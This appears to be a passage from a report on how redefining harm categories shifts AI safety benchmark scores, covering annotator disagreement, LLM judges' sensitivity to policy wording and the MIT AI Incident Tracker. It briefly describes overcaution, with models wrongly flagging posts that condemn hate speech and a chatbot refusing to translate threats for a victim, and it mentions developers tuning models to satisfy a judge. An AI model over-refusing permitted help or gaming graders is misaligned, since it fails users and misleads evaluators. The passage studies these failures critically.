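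Some of these steps look technical but involve value judgements. Adding up the counts treats every sign as equally bad, so two comparisons with furniture outweigh one with a disease. If the team hires crowdworkers because they cost less than members of the groups concerned, that choice also affects whose idea of an insult the data reflects. Someone with a disability might want the list to include calling disabled people "inspirational", which other annotators could easily take for praise.

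Harassment scores involve similar choices. A seemingly statistical rule, such as counting a message only if two out of three annotators flag it, will usually exclude a subtle kind of harassment that only one annotator in three recognises. The Replika study could count 800 complaints only because its working definition didn't require intent.

Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the measurement instruments. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, give only general definitions of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group can count as a stereotype. If researchers write down their definition as a separate step, users and campaigners can object to it without understanding the classifier.

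The team also has to check validity, or whether the scores measure what they are supposed to. If its new harassment scores were almost identical to its rudeness scores, it would probably be measuring rudeness. It should also consider how people will use the scores. Wallach and colleagues warn that a company using a measure of demeaning text to suppress such text could block replies to people who want help writing about their own experience of prejudice. The team needs to repeat these checks after a redefinition, because evidence that the old instructions worked is only weak evidence that the new ones do.

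### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to collect labels. In descriptive annotation, people give their own view of whether a message is hateful, while in prescriptive annotation they apply a written rule even if they disagree with it. This differs from the distinction between descriptive and ameliorative definitions, since a prescriptive team might apply a rule that only records ordinary usage.

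Descriptive annotation suits researchers who want to know how opinions differ, and prescriptive annotation suits companies that have to enforce one policy. Röttger and colleagues think many teams don't choose between them, so their labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a rule.

They illustrated the difference by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The table shows how much the members of each group agreed. Fleiss' kappa, like Cohen's, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

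| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 74% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

The third group, which matters most for redefinition, had a definition but agreed no more than people giving their own opinions, and tended to disagree about the same posts. So a team that only rewrites a one-sentence definition may get much the same labels as before. High agreement doesn't show that a rule is good, though, since annotators could agree almost perfectly when applying the three-refusal rule.

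After a harm category is redefined, prescriptive labels made under the old rule are of little use unless the annotators also recorded facts that the new rule depends on, such as how often the user objected. Descriptive labels are still correct records of what annotators thought at the time.

### How much people disagree about harm

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. They generated prompts at different levels of harm and chose mostly those near the middle. People disagreed most about prompts from the middle of the range to fairly near the top. One disputed prompt asked which tools the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

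The ratings depended partly on who gave them. People who had encountered more toxic behaviour online tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ratings. A company that replaces its annotators can therefore change its scores even if it keeps the same definition. But the effect was small, since the raters' characteristics alone explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for features of the prompts.

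People also rated prompts involving immediate physical dangers higher than those involving psychological or social harm. A team that based its definitions on average opinion might give little weight to what a persistent chatbot does to its users.

Other evidence suggests that most disagreements are mild. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rated prompts on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful, and more than one annotator rated 225 of the prompts. Annotators who disagreed typically differed by one point. A one-point difference matters less for an average score than for a pass-or-fail test, because the step from "uncertain safe" to "uncertain harmful" changes the verdict.

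Replacing human annotators with language models doesn't eliminate conflicting labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared the labels that several models gave to examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Any two models, even from the same family, gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the examples.

### How far scores move when only the definition changes

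Most large safety tests now use a language model as the judge. It reads a written policy and a record of what an AI system did, and rules the behavior safe or unsafe. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave four judges the same 200 records under a strict policy and then under a lenient one covering the same risks. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. All but one of the 398 changes were from unsafe to safe.

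These figures are probably higher than most teams would see, because Weng and colleagues deliberately filled half of their main sample with ambiguous cases, which make up only about a tenth of the source collection. Still, the judges clearly responded to the policy, as did a more capable judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which changed 59% of its verdicts.

Some judges also changed their verdicts when Weng and colleagues reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Three people confirmed that each new version was equivalent. Moving the exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the same test. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such effect, so better judges may solve this part of the problem.

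Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found larger effects from wording. Zhang wrote twelve sets of instructions with the same definition of harm and had one judge apply each set to six chatbots' replies to 400 harmful requests. The judge counted between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies as harmful, depending on the instructions. DeepSeek V3 ranked worst under all twelve sets, but whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked safer depended on the wording.

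The harassment score in Zhang's test didn't change, but there were only 25 harassment requests, and the judge found practically no harmful replies to them under any wording. The result is weak evidence about a chatbot that does sometimes harass people.

An LLM judge can also fail to apply a new definition. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested thirteen judges with revised safety rules. One version classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classified any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a request for support services. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed about 5% on average.

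The judges seem to have understood the rules, since most of them correctly applied an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe. They also changed their verdicts more than twice as often when Alloula and colleagues kept the revised rules but called the two classes "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". The most likely explanation is that the word "safe" made them rely on what they had learned in training.

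These results may be less contradictory than they look. Many of Weng and colleagues' cases are borderline, so a stricter or more lenient policy could easily change the verdict. Both of Alloula and colleagues' revised rules contradicted something the judges had probably learned firmly, for instance that a request for support services is harmless. If that explains the difference, a judge may adjust readily when asked to be stricter about borderline insults, but judge as before when asked to count affectionate messages that follow a refusal.

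### A better model with a worse score

The numbers in this example are invented. A company tests its old chatbot under definition 1 and finds harassment in 5% of outputs. A year later it tests a new chatbot under the broader definition 2 and finds 6%. The chatbot seems to have got worse. But suppose someone scores both chatbots under both definitions:

| | Definition 1 | Definition 2 |
|---|---|---|
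| Old model | 5% | 9% |
| New model | 3% | 6% |

The new model is better under either definition. The reported figure rose only because the company compared the old model's result under the old definition with the new model's result under the new definition.

It is natural to ask how much of the one-point rise is due to the model and how much to the definition. There are two ways to get from 5% to 6%, in percentage points:

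- Change the model first: (3 − 5) + (6 − 3) = −2 + 3 = +1
- Change the definition first: (9 − 5) + (6 − 9) = +4 − 3 = +1

If the model changes first, it accounts for a fall of two points and the definition for a rise of three. Calculating with the definition changing first is equally correct, and gives a fall of three points from the model and a rise of four from the definition.

They differ because the new model also improved on the cases that only definition 2 includes. Suppose definition 2 covers everything in definition 1 and adds sexual messages sent after a user has changed the subject. These extra messages make up 4% of the old model's outputs and 3% of the new model's. Comparing the models under definition 2 counts this one-point improvement towards the model, while comparing them under definition 1 leaves it out, so it appears as a smaller effect of the definition.

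The company could average the two answers, which gives −2.5 points for the model and +3.5 for the definition. Averaging treats the two orders equally, but it is only a convention. Publishing all four numbers is better, because a company that publishes a single comparison can choose the more flattering one. It could say that harassment fell by three points, using definition 2, when the fall under definition 1 is two points. Or it could say that harassment fell by 40%, using definition 1, when the fall under definition 2 is a third.

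With 1,000 independent outputs from each model, the difference between 5% and 6% is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The falls from 5% to 3% and from 9% to 6% are each more than two standard errors, so they are harder to attribute to chance.

The two definitions sometimes give opposite results. If the new model had scored 10% under definition 2 instead of 6%, it would have improved on the original cases and got worse on the extra ones. Whether it was safer overall would then depend on how much the extra cases matter, which can't be calculated from the table.

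### Three new categories in the MIT AI Incident Tracker

Redefinition affects incident counts in the same way. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The model rates each incident's severity in every harm category, from negligible to catastrophic. The tracker used to have ten categories, based on CSET's taxonomy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now lists thirteen, adding psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

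Visitors to the tracker's website can sort incidents by their highest rating in any category. Adding categories can raise that rating but cannot lower it, as long as the ratings in the original ten stay the same. Suppose 200 incidents were severe in at least one of the original categories and another 40 caused severe harm that was only psychological. Adding a category for psychological harm would increase the number of severe incidents from 200 to 240, even though no new incidents had occurred.

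The tracker's team avoids the worst of this by rating every incident on the new scale, so its charts use the same categories for all years. *Incident Tracker* (2025) records a similar change in June 2025, when the team replaced a 0–10 severity scale with a 1–5 scale and reclassified the whole dataset. But reclassifying doesn't correct charts that people have already copied into reports. For example, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page, written for an earlier version, described toxic and malicious content as growing more severe over seven years. Anyone extending that trend has to recalculate it from the current ratings.

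The team has also been revising the classifier. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was only 0.31 on another version of kappa. The team then compared eight language models with the experts' agreed answers, improved the instructions for another part of the classification, and planned to reclassify everything with an updated model. Differences between old and new charts could therefore come from new incidents, new categories or a new classifier.

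According to the tracker's website, the classifier's agreement with expert consensus is comparable to the agreement between two experts. For severity, that is a low standard, although ten incidents are too few to show exactly how low. The team could show the effect of the new categories with little effort by publishing one count for the original ten categories and another for all thirteen.

### Keeping old and new results comparable

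A team should give each definition a version number and print it beside every score. As Zhang recommends, it should also publish the judge's exact instructions and name the judge model, since either can change the result. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card", which also reports how often a judge's verdicts change when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning. CSET has kept the versions of its taxonomy separate. Hoffmann and Frase note that about 100 annotations made under the first remain available, and the second has a different name.

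Publishing the judge's instructions makes it easier for developers to train their models to satisfy the judge without behaving better. The team can reduce this risk by keeping the test prompts secret. Frequent new versions make scores harder to compare, so it makes sense to release small changes together, perhaps once a year, although this keeps faulty definitions in use for longer.

Version numbers let readers see that two scores may not be comparable, but to make them comparable, the team has to score a shared set of outputs under both definitions. *AgentAuditor* (2025) shows that this is feasible. It introduced ASSEBench, from which Weng and colleagues took many of their records, and people labelled the same 1,476 records under both a strict and a lenient standard.

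The team needs to save the old model's outputs, because the developer may have retired the model by the time the definition changes. Scoring two models under two definitions takes about twice as much labelling as scoring each under one. Saved conversations may contain private or distressing material. Old outputs may also lack the evidence a new definition requires. For example, if each test stopped after a single reply, as AILuminate's tests do, nobody can tell whether the chatbot would have persisted after the user refused.

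A team that uses a language model as a judge to rescore old outputs must check that it applies the new definition. In the invented example, suppose the judge recognised only a third of the cases that definition 2 added. The measured rate would be about 6.3% instead of 9% for the old model, and 4% instead of 6% for the new one. The team would conclude that the new definition made little difference. It should test the judge on cases whose labels ought to change, because a random sample would consist mostly of cases that the redefinition doesn't affect. Neutral names such as "1" and "2" may help, but Alloula and colleagues caution that a more adaptable judge is also more vulnerable to incorrect information.

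### Borderline cases, disagreement and wrongful refusals

ASSEBench's annotators also flagged borderline cases. A harassment benchmark could do the same and report, say, 3% clear violations and 2% borderline cases. If a new definition reclassified only borderline cases, readers would see that the clear violations had not changed. A company testing its own chatbot might call its embarrassing failures borderline. One safeguard is to have people apply the label without knowing which model produced the output, and to publish some of their decisions.

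Even when a definition is clear, a majority verdict can hide how much the annotators disagreed. Two chatbots might each fail 5% of a test, one for messages that all ten annotators called harassment and the other for messages that only six did. Publishing how the annotators split would reveal the difference and help the team predict which verdicts a future redefinition might reverse.

Measuring disagreement properly is expensive. Li and colleagues needed 15,000 ratings for 150 prompts, so a benchmark with many thousands of outputs could afford this only for a sample. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, which is hard to tell from a real difference of opinion unless annotators explain their answers. And a company deciding whether to release a chatbot needs a yes or a no, so somebody has to choose how many dissenters are enough to change the decision.

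A new definition can also lead a system to refuse or flag things it should allow. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, built definitions of hate speech from separate parts and gave them to three small language models. Adding a definition made Llama 3 miss less hate speech and Mistral raise fewer false alarms. When the researchers told Mistral that some offensive content isn't hate speech, its error rate on harmless posts that look hateful fell from 35% to 23%, but its error rate on some kinds of real hate speech rose from around 20% to 29%.

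Llama 3, the best of the three on that test, wrongly flagged 94% of posts that condemned hate speech, such as one saying that people who say they hate gay people are bigots. Today's models are much more capable, so these figures are out of date, but a broad definition of harassment could cause the same kind of mistake. For example, a chatbot might refuse to translate threatening messages for a woman who wants to show them to the police.

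The team should therefore match each new kind of violation with harmless requests that resemble it. If it starts counting messages to someone who has blocked the sender as violations, it should also test whether the chatbot will help a user draft a complaint about being blocked unfairly. Its existing tests for wrongful refusals won't be enough, because nobody wrote them for the new definition.

Measuring both missed harms and needless refusals requires more tests, and the two error rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose a new chatbot misses two fewer harassing messages in every hundred but wrongly refuses three more legitimate requests in every hundred. A simple average of the two error rates would make it look slightly worse, but only because the average gives both kinds of error equal weight. The team should report both rates and explain any weights it uses to combine them.
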